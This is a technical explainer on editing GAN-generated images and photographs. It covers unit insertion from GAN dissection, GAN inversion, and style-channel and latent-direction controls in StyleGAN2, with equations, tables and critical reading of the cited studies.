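Some of the gap between buildings and sky could therefore come from doors that were already in the image. A layer4 location covers 32×32 pixels, so one that mostly shows wall can contain the edge of a door or lie right next to one. If that door then spreads across the wall, it counts as a successful insertion into a building. Sky is rarely next to a door, so this would rarely happen there.

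It can't explain the whole gap, because several examples show new doors where there were none. A cleaner measurement would use only pictures without doors, or count separate door regions before and after the insertion. Bau and colleagues already split the segmenter's output into connected regions to define object parts, so counting door regions would take little extra work.

A similar problem could inflate the score for windows in particular, which is the highest score. An insertion that slightly lengthens a window and darkens its glass might make the segmenter change the label from "window" to "door". The door count would then rise by the window's whole area, although the picture had barely changed.

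### Following the change through the later layers

The forced values are identical everywhere, so whatever makes the outcome depend on the background has to happen after the insertion. To find out where, Bau and colleagues inserted the 20 door units at a sample of layer4 locations and measured how much every later layer changed. With r for the original activations and r′ for those after the insertion, the change in layer l is roughly

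$$D_l=\operatorname*{mean}_{u,\,p}\;\frac{\big|r'_{l,u}(p)-r_{l,u}(p)\big|}{m_{l,u}}$$

Here m is the average absolute activation of unit u in that layer. Dividing by it stops units with large activations from dominating the result. A change of 2 counts as 0.2 in a unit where m is 10, and as 2 in a unit where m is 1.

The change starts small, grows from layer to layer and peaks at layer12. In layer14, the last one before the colour layer, the change is larger when the object is inserted on or near a building and smaller near trees or sky. The average change is modest even at its peak. The chart in the talk summary has a scale that ends at 0.08, or 8% of a unit's usual activation.

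Part of the growth occurs because each convolution spreads the change to neighbouring locations, and the average appears to cover the whole feature map. At layer4 the insertion affects one location in 64, or 1.6% of the grid. The grid and neighbourhood sizes imply that it can reach up to 35% of the grid by layer12. The average would therefore rise even if the change at each affected location stayed equally strong.

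The position of the sky may also exaggerate the difference between backgrounds. The edge of the picture cuts off part of the area that an insertion in the top row of the 8×8 grid can affect, leaving at most 21% of layer12. Its average effect would therefore be lower than that of a central insertion even if the local effect were the same. Insertions in trees are less limited by the edge but also had weak effects, so the edge is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference.

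Bau and colleagues also plotted insertions that visibly changed the picture separately from those that didn't. The two curves have to differ by the end, because the colour layer computes the picture directly from layer14, so the picture can't visibly change unless layer14 does. How early the curves separate is more informative. Once earlier layers have started to draw a door, the layers that add its edges and texture will change a lot, so the peak at layer12 doesn't mark the layer that determines whether there will be a door.

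The initial change probably varies in size by location. Door units are likely to be close to zero in the sky and partly active on some walls, so forcing them to a fixed value should change them more in the sky. If so, inserting a door in the sky changes the units more but the final image less, which strengthens the case that later layers are responsible.

Bau and colleagues describe this as a "veto" by the later layers. They don't identify the weights or units responsible, and they end both the paper and the talk summary by asking why a door can't go in the sky and how the later layers suppress the signal. By writing "suppress", they assume part of the answer, because the signal could also fade for lack of support.

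The linear read-outs described earlier can score how door-like a location's activations are. Training one for each layer and applying it after trying to insert a door in the sky would show whether the door score rises in layers 5 and 6 and then collapses, or never rises. A collapse would suggest that later layers actively suppress the door.

### Why insertions fail

Bau and colleagues interpret the failures as evidence of learned structure. The project page says that the network "understands when it can and cannot compose objects". The 2020 paper says more carefully that the generator has learned a computational structure that prevents nonsensical output such as a door in a tree. In his thesis, Bau writes that activating neurons reveals rules about objects and their context. A missing door has several other possible explanations, some of which don't require any rule about where doors belong.

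Segmenter errors could make the measured effect in the sky too low. The segmenter is already less reliable on distorted pictures, and it might also miss doors in strange places. Its training photographs are unlikely to show a door in the sky, so it might easily label a floating door "building" or "sky". But these errors can't explain why so little changes in the later layers, because the tracing experiment doesn't use the segmenter and also found weak effects near trees and sky. In an example from 2020 with the door units switched on over a tree, the finished picture has no new door either.

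A second possibility is that the later layers cannot process the forced values correctly in that setting. The 2018 values come from places with doors, where the surrounding activations are those of a wall. The unaltered generator may never produce high door activations together with strong sky activations. If so, the later layers were never trained on that combination, and the absence of a door might be an accident rather than a learned restriction.

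Bau and colleagues report that switching on door units in the sky or on trees usually has no effect at all. If this were only because the later layers had never processed such an input, the results should be more varied, with smears, odd colours or half a door. The later layers may well have learned to ignore weak door signals in the sky, because door units must fluctuate a little there in ordinary pictures and the discriminator would penalise any trace of a door. That training could also lead them to ignore strong signals.

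One way to check is to increase the forced values gradually. If a door appears in the sky at twice or four times the usual value, the background only raises the amount of door signal that the later layers need. If the picture breaks up without ever showing a door, a stronger signal isn't enough to produce one there.

I think the most likely explanation is that the door units are only part of what the generator needs to draw a door. A real door always has a wall around it, so the layers that draw doors could rely on wall units as well as door units. The wall units are already active on a building, so switching on the 20 door units is enough to draw a door, but in the sky the wall units are inactive.

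The way Bau and colleagues chose the units makes this more plausible. Their 2018 search took its insertion examples from places that had no door but where setting all 512 units to their door values would produce one. If most of these places were on buildings, the search was unlikely to pick wall units, because they were already on and switching them on would add nothing. The 2020 ranking would also leave out wall units, because a wall extends far beyond its doors, so a unit that matches the wall has a low IoU with doors. Both methods would therefore tend to find units that turn a piece of wall into a door, so it isn't surprising that these units fail where there is no wall.

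A door could also fail to appear because sky units cancel the door signal. As a simplified example, let d, w and s be the strengths of the door, wall and sky signals at a location, each either 0 or 1, and suppose a later unit draws a door when its input is positive. That input could be d + w − 1.5 if a door requires a wall, or d − 2s if sky blocks the door.

| Location and change | Needs a wall: d + w − 1.5 | Blocked by sky: d − 2s |
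|---|---|---|
| Wall, door units on | 0.5 (door) | 1 (door) |
| Sky, door units on | −0.5 (no door) | −1 (no door) |
| Sky, door units on, sky units off | −0.5 (no door) | 1 (door) |
| Sky, door and wall units on | 0.5 (door) | −1 (no door) |

The first two rows, which correspond to the experiments Bau and colleagues ran, come out the same under both mechanisms. The last two rows would distinguish the two mechanisms. Both tests are feasible because layer4 of the church generator has units that match sky, and others that match stone and the upper halves of buildings. The real network could use both mechanisms, in which case a door might appear only if both changes are made.

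The existing results somewhat favor the need for a wall over blocking. The need for a wall explains the failures in sky and trees with one requirement, whereas blocking needs a separate signal for each unsuitable background. It also fits the success with windows, since a window supplies a frame and an opening as well as a wall. But a wall alone can't be enough, because most locations didn't respond, probably including many on buildings.

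A stricter test would be to force all 512 units at a sky location to their average door values. Across all backgrounds, this usually produces a door, but Bau and colleagues don't break the result down by background. In the sky, it would supply the missing wall signal and remove the sky signal at that location, but leave the sky around it. If a door still didn't appear, the surrounding locations would have to be responsible, and forcing a larger block of locations would show how far their influence extends.

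Inserting a door at a tree may fail for a different reason. If the generator does compute the walls that ablation revealed behind trees, the inserted door could be there too, hidden by the leaves. One test is to switch on the door units at a tree and then switch off the tree units. The hidden wall might already have a door, so the control is to switch off the tree units alone. If a door appeared only with both changes, it would mean that the later layers had processed the inserted door but drawn the tree over it.

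## Applying unit edits to a real photograph

Every edit so far started from a picture the generator had drawn, because only such a picture comes with activations to change. To add a dome to a photograph of a real church, an editor first has to find activations from which the generator would draw that church, a step called inversion. The match is usually rough for photographs, so much of the work on photo editing deals with the detail that inversion loses.

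Inverting a photograph can be worth the effort because simple arithmetic works better on a generator's inputs than on pixels. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Leveraging Pre-trained Generative Adversarial Networks for Image Editing*, illustrate this with two pictures of a tower. Blending their pixels leaves obvious artefacts, but inverting both pictures, blending the resulting inputs and generating an image from the blend gives a plausible tower.

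### Finding the activations behind a photograph

Bau, Strobelt and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Photo Manipulation with a Generative Image Prior*, applied unit edits to photographs. Their work first appeared in 2019 and uses Progressive GANs that draw 256×256 pixels, as the dissection experiments did. They search for the layer4 feature map r, since that is where they edit the units, and do so in two steps:

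1. A ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, learns to predict the activations from a picture, which gives a first estimate in a single pass.
2. Gradient descent improves the estimate by reducing the difference between the photograph x and the reconstruction f(r).

Both steps use the same measure of difference:

$$\mathcal{L}(x,r)=\lVert x-f(r)\rVert_1+10\sum_i\frac{1}{M_i}\big\lVert F^{(i)}(x)-F^{(i)}(f(r))\big\rVert_1$$

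The first term compares colours pixel by pixel. The second compares the features that each layer F⁽ⁱ⁾ of an image classifier computes from the two pictures. M_i is the number of features in layer i.

Gradient descent could easily push the 32,768 numbers in r into a combination that the generator never produces. Bau and colleagues had no explicit statistics for r to prevent this, so they adjusted the outputs of the three earlier layers and computed r from those. As in the earlier search for missing objects, inversion works almost perfectly on generated pictures. On photographs, the reconstruction keeps the rough shapes and colours but loses fine detail, along with the people and vehicles that the church generator can't draw.

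### Editing the units and restoring the photograph

The unit edit is the earlier insertion formula with an adjustable strength s:

$$r_e=(1-\alpha_c)\odot r+\alpha_c\odot(s\,p_c)$$

Here α_c is 1 for the units of class c at the locations the user selected and 0 everywhere else, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The vector p_c, which holds each unit's average activation for the class, replaces k. Setting s to 0 gives ablation, and a positive s gives insertion.

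Taking p_c from a reference picture instead of the average changes an object's appearance, but Bau and colleagues call this method brittle. It could change a dome's shape but not its colour, while trees varied more.

Drawing the picture from r_e would make the requested change, but it would also replace the rest of the photograph with the rough reconstruction. To avoid this, Bau and colleagues tried retraining the later layers until they reproduced the photograph, but the generator became oversensitive to small changes in its activations and drew unrealistic artefacts.

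They found a gentler way to adapt it. All of the original weights stay fixed, and a small extra network produces a correction δ for every activation at the four finest scales, which are 32×32 to 256×256 in this generator. Each activation there is multiplied by 1 + δ. The extra network takes no input, starts from random weights and trains on this one photograph, minimizing

$$\big\lVert(x'-x)\odot(1-m)\big\rVert_1+0.1\sum_l\lVert\delta_l\rVert^2$$

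where x′ is the new picture and m is a mask of the area the user painted. The first term makes the picture match the photograph outside the painted area. The second keeps the corrections small, so that the later layers still respond to the unit edit roughly as they did before.

The final render takes 1,000 training steps, or just under 30 seconds on one graphics card, and the fitting must be repeated after every edit. In a test without edits, the average peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR, higher is better) was 30.6 after 1,000 steps and 24.6 after 100, which means typical errors of about 7.5 and 15 brightness levels out of 255.

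The extra network produces one set of corrections per scale, about 3.9 million values in total, which is 20 times the number of colour values in the picture. It can't set them all independently, but it is still flexible enough to add detail that the generator lacks. Cars and lampposts in new church photographs therefore remain in the final picture even though the church generator doesn't draw them. A close match outside the painted area isn't evidence that the generator can represent what is there.

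In *Exploiting Deep Generative Prior for Versatile Image Restoration and Manipulation*, also from 2020, Pan, Zhan and colleagues let the generator change during inversion. They reported more faithful reconstructions of real pictures and used the method to restore missing colour, patches and resolution.

### Comparison with ordinary blending

A simpler alternative is to cut the new dome out of the generated picture and blend it into the photograph. Bau and colleagues compared their render with four blending methods and two simpler versions of their own method. They had 206 crowd workers choose the more realistic result in 1,200 pairwise comparisons per method, spread over 20 edited pictures.

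| Alternative | Share of workers' choices it won against the full method |
|---|---|
| Color transfer | 16.8% |
| Error-tolerant compositing | 43.6% |
| Poisson blending | 44.2% |
| Laplacian pyramid blending | 47.2% |
| Generator without adaptation | 37.4% |
| Generator with retrained weights | 33.1% |

The full method won every comparison, but its lead over Laplacian blending was tiny. Even if all 1,200 judgements had been independent, chance alone could have moved the result by almost three percentage points either way, and they weren't fully independent, because about 60 of them concerned each picture. The safer conclusion is that adaptation clearly improves on the unadapted generator and does at least as well as good blending.

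The study also compares only rendering methods. Every method in the table started from the same unit edits, so the results don't measure how often an edit does what the user wanted. Bau and colleagues show one failure that better rendering can't fix, in which a user zeroes the chair units to remove all the chairs from a room, but distorted pieces resembling chair legs remain.

### The painting interface

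Bau and colleagues built two versions of a painting program around these edits. The original GAN Paint demo works on generated pictures. Each button is labeled with a concept, such as "door" or "brick", and controls 20 units. Bau and colleagues say they chose the units with the highest IoU for that concept. Drawing with the brush activates those units under the stroke, and erasing sets them to zero. The project page calls the demo one of the first image editors to use GANs, and the first to let people paint concepts by changing activations directly.

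The later version accepts uploaded photographs. After inversion, the user picks an object, a brush size and one of three strengths, then draws or erases. A history panel lists the edits in order, and the user can remove any one of them.

Waiting half a minute after every stroke would make painting impractical, so the program shows a preview first. The preview uses the retrained weights that Bau and colleagues rejected for the final picture. These weights don't depend on the edit, so the program fits them only once, when it receives the photograph. The preview has more artefacts than the final picture but appears at interactive speed.

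The program converts each brush stroke to the 8×8 grid of layer4, so a user can't place a door with pixel precision. The later layers also determine how the object looks and, as the door experiments showed, may not draw it at all.

### Close reconstructions and clean edits

The search for a match can use several of StyleGAN2's spaces. W contains the intermediate latent vectors, each with 512 numbers shared by all layers. W+ allows a different vector for each of the 18 layers in a 1024×1024 generator, for a total of 9,216 numbers. S contains the 9,088 style channels, which the search can adjust directly.

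In their 2020 study of style channels, Wu and colleagues ran the same optimisation in W, W+ and S. Reconstructions were closest to the photograph in S, followed by W+ and then W, but edits looked most natural in W, followed by W+ and then S. A search in W stays near the images the generator normally draws, so it misses details of the photograph. A search in S can reach unusual combinations of styles that reproduce the photograph but give unnatural results when edited.

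S allows more freedom than W+ even though it has fewer numbers. In W+, one vector often sets the styles for both a convolution and the colour output at the same resolution, so the two can't vary independently. In the finest layers, 512 numbers control as few as 64 styles. Across all layers, W+ can vary the 9,088 styles in at most 7,040 independent ways.

Wu and colleagues compromised by training an encoder to predict the style channels, then running about 50 steps of optimisation instead of a few thousand. They trained the encoder on faces reduced to 128×128 pixels, and its reconstructions looked like over-compressed photographs. The short optimisation removed these flaws, and the team could then edit the faces without visible artefacts. They think the encoder starts the search close to the pictures the generator normally draws, and that 50 steps are too few to leave that region.

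The method for Progressive GAN handles the same conflict differently, by searching through earlier layers to keep r close to normal and leaving the exact match to corrections at the finer scales. This gives both a close match and a usable edit, but the corrections must be fitted again each time.

### Photo editing in 2025 and 2026

Most research on photo editing has moved away from GANs. *Instruction-based Image Editing* (Zang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 70 methods that edit a picture from a written instruction. GAN methods were prominent from 2019 to 2023 but mostly handled narrow subjects such as faces and hair. Diffusion models have dominated since 2022, and newer designs also combine image generation with language models.

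Some diffusion editors still use inversion, which for a diffusion model means recovering the noise from which it would produce the photograph. *Reversible Inversion for Training-Free Exemplar-guided Image Editing* (2025) notes that this often drifts from the original and takes extra time. *Query-Kontext* (2025) adds that editing without further training often fails to follow detailed instructions or preserve a person's identity. The alternative, which began with InstructPix2Pix, is to train on examples that each contain a picture, an instruction and the edited result.

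The trained editors take the photograph as an input, so they don't have to search for a matching latent vector. *MSRAMIE* (2026) describes two mainstream designs. Qwen-Image-Edit encodes the photograph in two ways for a diffusion transformer, while FLUX Kontext and FLUX.2 [klein] join the text and the photograph into one sequence. Among commercial models, *MIEScore* (2026) found GPT-Image-2 and Nano-Banana-Pro strongest overall at edits that combine several source pictures. In *From Evaluation to Evolution* (2026), the same two models beat the open FLUX.2 [dev] on most scores for editing a single picture.

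These systems can still lose detail, partly because many of them compress the photograph before editing and decode it afterwards. *Déjà-VAE* (2026) measured how much the background changed over successive edits with FLUX.2 [klein], using LPIPS, a perceptual distance for which lower is better. The distance was 0.383 after ten edits and 0.671 after 40. Correcting the compression step reduced these to 0.206 and 0.219, so repeated encoding and decoding probably caused much of the damage.

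Faces are a harder test because people notice small changes in them. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) found that most models preserved identity best when changing hair and worst when changing pose. On one of its test sets, even the best model's identity score dropped by 22% on average.

### Remaining uses of GAN inversion

GAN inversion is still used mainly in specialised work, though new encoders continue to appear. *MambaStyle* (2025) presents one that reproduced details such as flowers in a woman's hair, and reports that earlier encoders struggled to add realistic glasses without changing the person's face. *Style-Aware Gloss Control for Generative Non-Photorealistic Rendering* (2026) uses a StyleGAN2 variant and an encoder to control how glossy objects look in artistic styles. *Geometry Preserving Loss Functions Promote Improved Adaptation of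 Blackbox Generative Model* (2026) uses inversion to adapt a generator to a new kind of picture.

Another use is anomaly detection. A generator trained only on normal pictures should have trouble reproducing a defect, so the difference between a picture and its reconstruction can reveal one. A closer reconstruction isn't necessarily better for this purpose, so *Quantum-Assisted Generative Anomaly Detection* (2026) evaluates changes to the inverted code by their effect on anomaly scores.

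In *Localized Latent Editing for Dose-Response Modeling in Botulinum Toxin Injection Planning*, Arnaud, Daoudi and Guerreschi (2026) make the most detailed recent case for choosing a GAN. They simulate how injections would change a patient's face. They invert a photograph into W+ with an encoder and 30 optimisation steps, because the encoder alone does poorly on severely asymmetric faces. To find a direction that changes only one eyebrow, they paste a more symmetrical eyebrow into the photograph and invert the result. W+ can't represent the sharp seam around the patch, so inversion removes it. The difference between the codes for the original and edited photographs gives the direction.

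Arnaud and colleagues say they prefer StyleGAN2 to a diffusion model because adding these directions changes the face smoothly, and because a doctor moving a slider needs a new picture in under a second. They don't test a diffusion model.

On 71 photographs of nine patients, the simulated faces explained at most 34% of the variation in how a facial measurement changed after treatment, and almost none for overall asymmetry. Predicting the measurements directly, without generating a face, worked better for three of the six measures. For the distance between the outer eyebrow and the nose, the direct method explained 67% of the variation and the simulated faces 28%. Arnaud and colleagues therefore recommend the direct method for numerical estimates and the simulated faces for showing a doctor what the result might look like.

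## Choosing between units, style channels and latent directions

Bau and colleagues added a dome to a church by forcing a set of units to high values where a user had painted. Arnaud and colleagues changed one eyebrow by moving a latent code in a fixed direction, which can alter every layer of the generator. StyleGAN2 also has an intermediate control, the style channel, which scales one unit across the whole picture. These three controls differ in how much of the picture they affect, what it takes to find them and what else they change.

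### The reach of each edit

Let r_u(p) be the activation of unit u at location p, s_u its style and w the intermediate latent vector. The three edits are

$$r_u(p)\leftarrow k_u\ \text{ for } p\in P,\qquad s_u\leftarrow s_u+\beta,\qquad w\leftarrow w+\alpha n$$

Only the first includes a set of locations P, so only the unit edit lets a user choose where the change goes.

A style channel can still have a local effect, because the unit it scales may be active in only one part of the picture. Suppose a unit has an activation of 4 at the ears and 0 everywhere else. Doubling its style affects the next convolution as if the activation at the ears were 8, while the rest stays at 0. A style channel can therefore strengthen or weaken what a unit already contributes, but it has little effect where the unit is close to zero. Demodulation also weakens the other units slightly, by about 0.3% when one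 style is doubled in a layer of 512 units with similar weights and styles.

Of the three, a latent direction n has the broadest effect. If A is the linear map from w to a layer's styles, moving w by αn changes those styles by αAn. One direction therefore changes up to 9,088 style channels together, in fixed proportions. Kafri and colleagues argue that latent edits struggle with local changes because a single code influences the entire picture.

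### Directions from labelled pictures

Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *InterFaceGAN*, find a direction by separating faces that have an attribute from faces that don't:

1. Generate 500,000 faces and score each one with an attribute classifier, for example for glasses.
2. Keep the latent vectors of the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces.
3. Use 70% of these to train a linear support vector machine, which finds a flat boundary between the two groups.
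4. Take the unit vector n perpendicular to the boundary and add a multiple of it to any latent vector.

The boundaries are trained only on faces from the two ends of the ranking because the classifier is unreliable on ambiguous cases, such as middle-aged faces. In a Progressive GAN, the boundaries correctly sorted more than 95% of the held-out extreme faces and more than 75% of the 480,000 faces in the middle.

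The method needs a classifier trained on annotated photographs. Without such a classifier, people have to label the generated pictures. Shen and colleagues labeled 4,000 faulty faces and found a "quality" direction that corrected some of the faults, so moving along a latent direction can have a similar effect to switching off artifact units.

Moving along a latent direction typically changes related attributes too. On 2,000 Progressive GAN faces, the glasses direction raised the average score for glasses by 0.24 and the score for "male" by 0.37. The age direction raised age by 0.50 and "male" by 0.35. The generator learned these correlations from its training photographs, in which older men are more likely to wear glasses.

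To separate two attributes, Shen and colleagues subtract from one direction the part that lies along the other:

$$n_1'=n_1-(n_1^{\top}n_2)\,n_2$$

If n₁ is (0.8, 0.6) and n₂ is (1, 0), subtracting n₁'s projection onto n₂ leaves (0, 0.6), which is perpendicular to n₂. In Progressive GAN, this correction let Shen and colleagues age a face without making it more masculine. It doesn't help in StyleGAN's W space, where the directions are already almost perpendicular. Ageing a face there could still add glasses. Perpendicular directions have independent effects only if each attribute changes linearly with w, and Shen and colleagues suggest that their linear boundaries may not be accurate enough in W.

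Another problem is that large steps make the face stop looking like the same person. Nearly all random latent vectors lie within five units of any boundary, so a large step moves the vector into a region the generator was rarely trained on.

### Directions without labels

In *GANSpace*, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) look for the directions in which a generator's latent vectors vary most. The random vector z has no such directions because its distribution is the same in every direction, but the mapping network turns z into a vector w that varies more in some directions than in others. They therefore compute w for many random z and use principal component analysis to find the perpendicular directions of greatest variation.

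The first 20 or so components contain all the large changes in viewpoint and geometry, and later ones change appearance and detail. The first 100 are enough to describe a picture's overall look, and the other 412 make subtle differences. Finding the components requires no labels, but someone has to look at what each one does and name it.

The components often mix attributes. In a StyleGAN2 face generator, the second component turns the head and also changes gender. Härkönen and colleagues got a fairly pure rotation by applying it only to the first three layers. Other mixtures remained even when they limited the layers. Making a car sportier put it on a more open road, and turning a dog's head often opened its mouth. The researchers suggest both mixtures come from the training photographs.

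Some edits had little or no effect on certain faces, just as trying to add a door to the sky fails. A direction that adds wrinkles to adults did almost nothing to children, and the lipstick direction had little effect on men. Moving many channels at once therefore doesn't override the generator's restrictions on which features can appear together.

Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, don't generate any pictures at all. Their method, SeFa, looks for the unit vector that the generator's first linear map A stretches most:

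$$n^*=\arg\max_{\lVert n\rVert=1}\lVert An\rVert^2$$

The solutions are the eigenvectors of AᵀA with the largest eigenvalues, and computing them takes less than a second. In StyleGAN, A is the map from w to the styles, stacked for the layers the user chooses. *OptGAN* (2022) describes SeFa as approximately principal component analysis of the weights, whereas GANSpace applies principal component analysis to latent vectors. SeFa therefore ranks directions by how strongly the styles respond to them, while GANSpace ranks them by how much w normally varies along them.

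A large change in the styles may not make a visible or meaningful change in the image. Annotators looked at the top 50 SeFa directions for the two bottom layers of a church generator and found only 15 with an obvious effect. SeFa also found no direction for glasses, which Shen and Zhou attribute to glasses being a small change. In their tests on a Progressive GAN, the best available direction for glasses raised the glasses score by 0.09 and the "male" score by 0.55, and its scores were identical to those of the gender direction.

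Shen and Zhou, who developed SeFa, also compared it with GANSpace on a StyleGAN face generator. People judged that SeFa changed the intended attribute better in 59% of cases, a modest lead, and FID was practically the same (7.36 against 7.43). In *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023) later confirmed that GANSpace gives high-quality edits that can be highly entangled. They found that replacing principal component analysis with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions, improved both the quality and the separation of the edits.

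### Choosing the layers

The simplest way to reduce a direction's side effects is to apply it only to certain layers, but this requires knowing what each layer controls. Yang, Shen and Zhou (2019), in *Semantic Hierarchy Emerges in Deep Generative Representations for Scene Synthesis*, tested this on a StyleGAN trained on bedrooms, living rooms and dining rooms. They used classifier boundaries to find directions, much as in InterFaceGAN, then applied each direction to a few layers at a time and scored the new pictures. They also asked 20 people which layers gave the most appropriate result.

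| Layers | Grid | Best suited to | People who chose these layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 4×4 | Room layout | 95% |
| 2–5 | 8×8 and 16×16 | Objects | 90% |
| 6–11 | 32×32 to 128×128 | Attributes such as lighting | 85% |
| 12–13 | 256×256 | Colour scheme | 75% |

The human judgements matter because the automatic score counts increases in an attribute and treats decreases as zero. An edit that changes the picture at random will sometimes increase the attribute, so its average score will be above zero. Applying a scene-category direction to layers 0 and 1, for example, only changed the viewpoint unpredictably.

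"Objects" here means the set of objects that distinguishes one kind of room from another. When Yang and colleagues turned living rooms into bedrooms, sofas became beds and pillows, while a lamp could stay where it was. So layers 2–5 are the ones to edit to change the kind of room, but the experiment doesn't show that a direction can add one chosen object. The result agrees well with the dissection of Progressive GAN, where the variety of object units peaked between layer4 and layer6, on grids of the same two sizes.

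Faces follow a similar order, though less neatly. When Shen and colleagues applied their StyleGAN pose direction to all 18 layers, the pose score rose by 0.51, and applying it to layers 0 and 1 alone raised it by 0.42. For gender, layers 2 and 3 alone gave 0.44 of the total rise of 0.45. Restricting the edit to these layers loses little for either attribute. Age is spread over more layers. Its direction raised the score by 0.54 when applied to all layers, but by only about 0.2 when applied to each of three pairs of layers between 2 and 7.

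An edit restricted to certain layers still affects the whole picture. To confine an edit to one region, Kafri and colleagues trained a network that takes several style codes and blends them channel by channel, so that one code controls the hair, for example, and another the face. A further code sets the pose and layout so that the parts fit together. A user can then apply a GANSpace direction to the hair code alone, but this requires training the extra network.

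### How well style channels separate attributes

If each style channel controlled one attribute, many of these corrections would be unnecessary. Wu and colleagues measured how close StyleGAN2 comes to this by generating 500,000 faces and scoring them with 40 attribute classifiers. They kept the 31 attributes that were common enough and trained simple models to predict each one from the numbers in a latent code. They then computed three scores, each with a maximum of 1:

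- *Disentanglement* is high if each number helps to predict only one attribute.
- *Completeness* is high if each attribute depends on only one number.
- *Informativeness* measures how accurate the predictions are.

| Test pictures | Space | Numbers | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary faces | Z | 512 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Ordinary faces | W | 512 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
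| Ordinary faces | S | 9,088 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Faces from mixed codes | W+ | 9,216 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Faces from mixed codes | S | 9,088 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

Z contains the original random vectors and S the style channels. The comparison with W+ uses a different set of pictures, made by giving every layer its own random w. These look less natural, and only 25 attributes were common enough to include. S scores 0.75 on one set and 0.63 on the other, so the matching scores of 0.54 for W and W+ don't mean that they are equally disentangled.

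The count of numbers in S doesn't by itself explain its higher score. S has almost 18 times as many numbers as W, which could make it easier to have a separate number for each attribute, but W+ has slightly more than S and still scores lower. Wu and colleagues point out that each number in W+ affects all the styles in a layer, while a style channel affects one unit. This resembles the rotated units in AlexNet. W+ and S predict the attributes almost equally well, so they hold much the same information, but individual numbers in S match individual attributes more closely.

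As with the linear read-outs, accurate prediction doesn't prove control, so one still has to change a channel to find out what it does.

### Finding the right channel

Wu and colleagues describe two ways to search. The first finds channels that act on a particular region. For each of 1,000 pictures, they compute a gradient map G_u, which shows how strongly each part of the picture responds to a small change in style u. They reduce the map to 32×32 cells and compare it with the segmenter's mask M_c for each class:

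$$\mathrm{OC}_{u,c}=\frac{|(G_u>t)\cap M_c|}{|M_c|^2}$$

The threshold t makes the marked area as large as the class's region, and squaring the region's size in the denominator gives small regions higher scores. Covering half of a 20-cell mouth scores 10/400 = 0.025, while covering half of a 200-cell head of hair scores 100/40,000 = 0.0025. A channel counts as local if the same class scores highest in most pictures and does so at least twice as often as any other class.

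This test measures influence on the pixels, whereas the IoU used for units measures only where the unit is active. The number of local channels varied a lot between generators:

| StyleGAN2 generator | Local channels | All channels acting on feature maps | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 1,871 | 6,048 | 30.9% |
| Cars | 913 | 5,952 | 15.3% |
| Bedrooms | 421 | 5,376 | 7.8% |

Part of this gap may come from the test. A class can't rank first in a picture where it doesn't appear, so a channel that only changes lamps can't qualify unless most bedrooms have a lamp. By contrast, almost every face has a mouth and hair. The bedroom count is therefore probably too low, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

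Local channels also need a human check. For each face region, Wu and colleagues judged between four and ten of the ten most local channels to be meaningful. The ear channels included separate controls for the ear's visibility, its shape and an earring. None of the 3,040 channels on the colour-output blocks acted locally.

The second search starts from examples of the attribute, such as faces with grey hair. It compares each style with its mean μ and standard deviation σ over ordinary generated faces:

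$$\delta_u=\frac{s_u-\mu_u}{\sigma_u},\qquad \theta_u=\frac{|\operatorname{mean}(\delta_u)|}{\operatorname{sd}(\delta_u)}$$

The mean and standard deviation of δ are calculated over the examples. If δ has a mean of 2 in grey-haired faces and a standard deviation of 0.5, θ is 4. If the standard deviation is 4 instead, θ is only 0.5. A high θ therefore means that the style differs from its ordinary value in nearly every example. This method requires no negative examples, which would have to include every other hair colour.

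Wu and colleagues tested whether small sets of examples could identify channels for sideburns, smiling and grey hair. They used 20 examples, compared with InterFaceGAN's 20,000 labelled faces, and searched only the channels that act on the relevant region. The top five included a working channel more than 92% of the time. But they already knew that these three attributes had working channels, so the result is weak evidence of how likely the search is to succeed with a new attribute.

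### Where one channel is enough

To see how many attributes have their own channel, Wu and colleagues ranked channels for each of 26 attributes, using 1,000 examples per attribute, and tested the top 30. They found at least one working channel for 16 of the 26 attributes, and for 14 of those the highest-ranked channel worked.

The count of 16 is approximate. Arched and bushy eyebrows are among the ten failures, although the gradient maps revealed a channel for each. The 16 also include earrings, whose channel changes gender as well, and black and blond hair, which share one channel. Wu and colleagues had already dropped 14 of the original 40 attributes, nine of them because they were too rare in the generated faces.

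The remaining failures include "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones", each of which involves several visible changes. There is no channel for age, but there are channels for wrinkles, grey hair and glasses. Liu and colleagues note that smiling and ageing both cause wrinkles, so a control for either one has to change a feature they share.

Combining channels can fill some of these gaps. *StyleMC* (Kocasarı, Dirik and colleagues, 2021) searches S for a direction that moves pictures towards a written description. CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a text, guides the search, which uses 128 generated pictures and takes about five seconds. In the paper's examples, one channel was enough to make hair blonde, but a single-channel attempt at a mohawk added glasses. A combination of channels produced the mohawk. The paper shows pictures rather than measurements for this comparison.

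When a single style channel controls an attribute, editing it seems to have fewer side effects than moving along a latent direction. Wu and colleagues compared their channels with InterFaceGAN and GANSpace using "attribute dependency", the average change in all the other attribute scores when an edit changes the target score by a set amount. Each change is divided by that score's usual spread. Single channels had the lowest attribute dependency at every plotted edit strength, and also changed the person's identity less.

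Wu and colleagues, who developed the channel method, ran the comparison. It covers only gender, grey hair and lipstick, which all three methods could control, and leaves out age, which the channel method can't control. The classifiers are also imperfect. For example, the lipstick classifier could score a man wearing lipstick as having none, so they used changes in the scores instead of yes-or-no answers. The results are good evidence for preferring a single channel for a narrow facial attribute, but weak evidence about scenes, where far fewer channels passed the test for local effects.

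### From goal to control

Progressive GAN has no style channels, so the choice there is between units and latent directions. In StyleGAN2, all three are available:

| Goal | First control to try | What finding it takes | Likely side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add or remove an object at a chosen place | Units at those locations | A segmenter that knows the object | Nearby pixels change, and insertion may do nothing in an unsuitable place |
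| Change one narrow feature, such as hair colour | One style channel | 10–30 examples, then a check of the top few channels | The feature changes wherever it appears in the picture |
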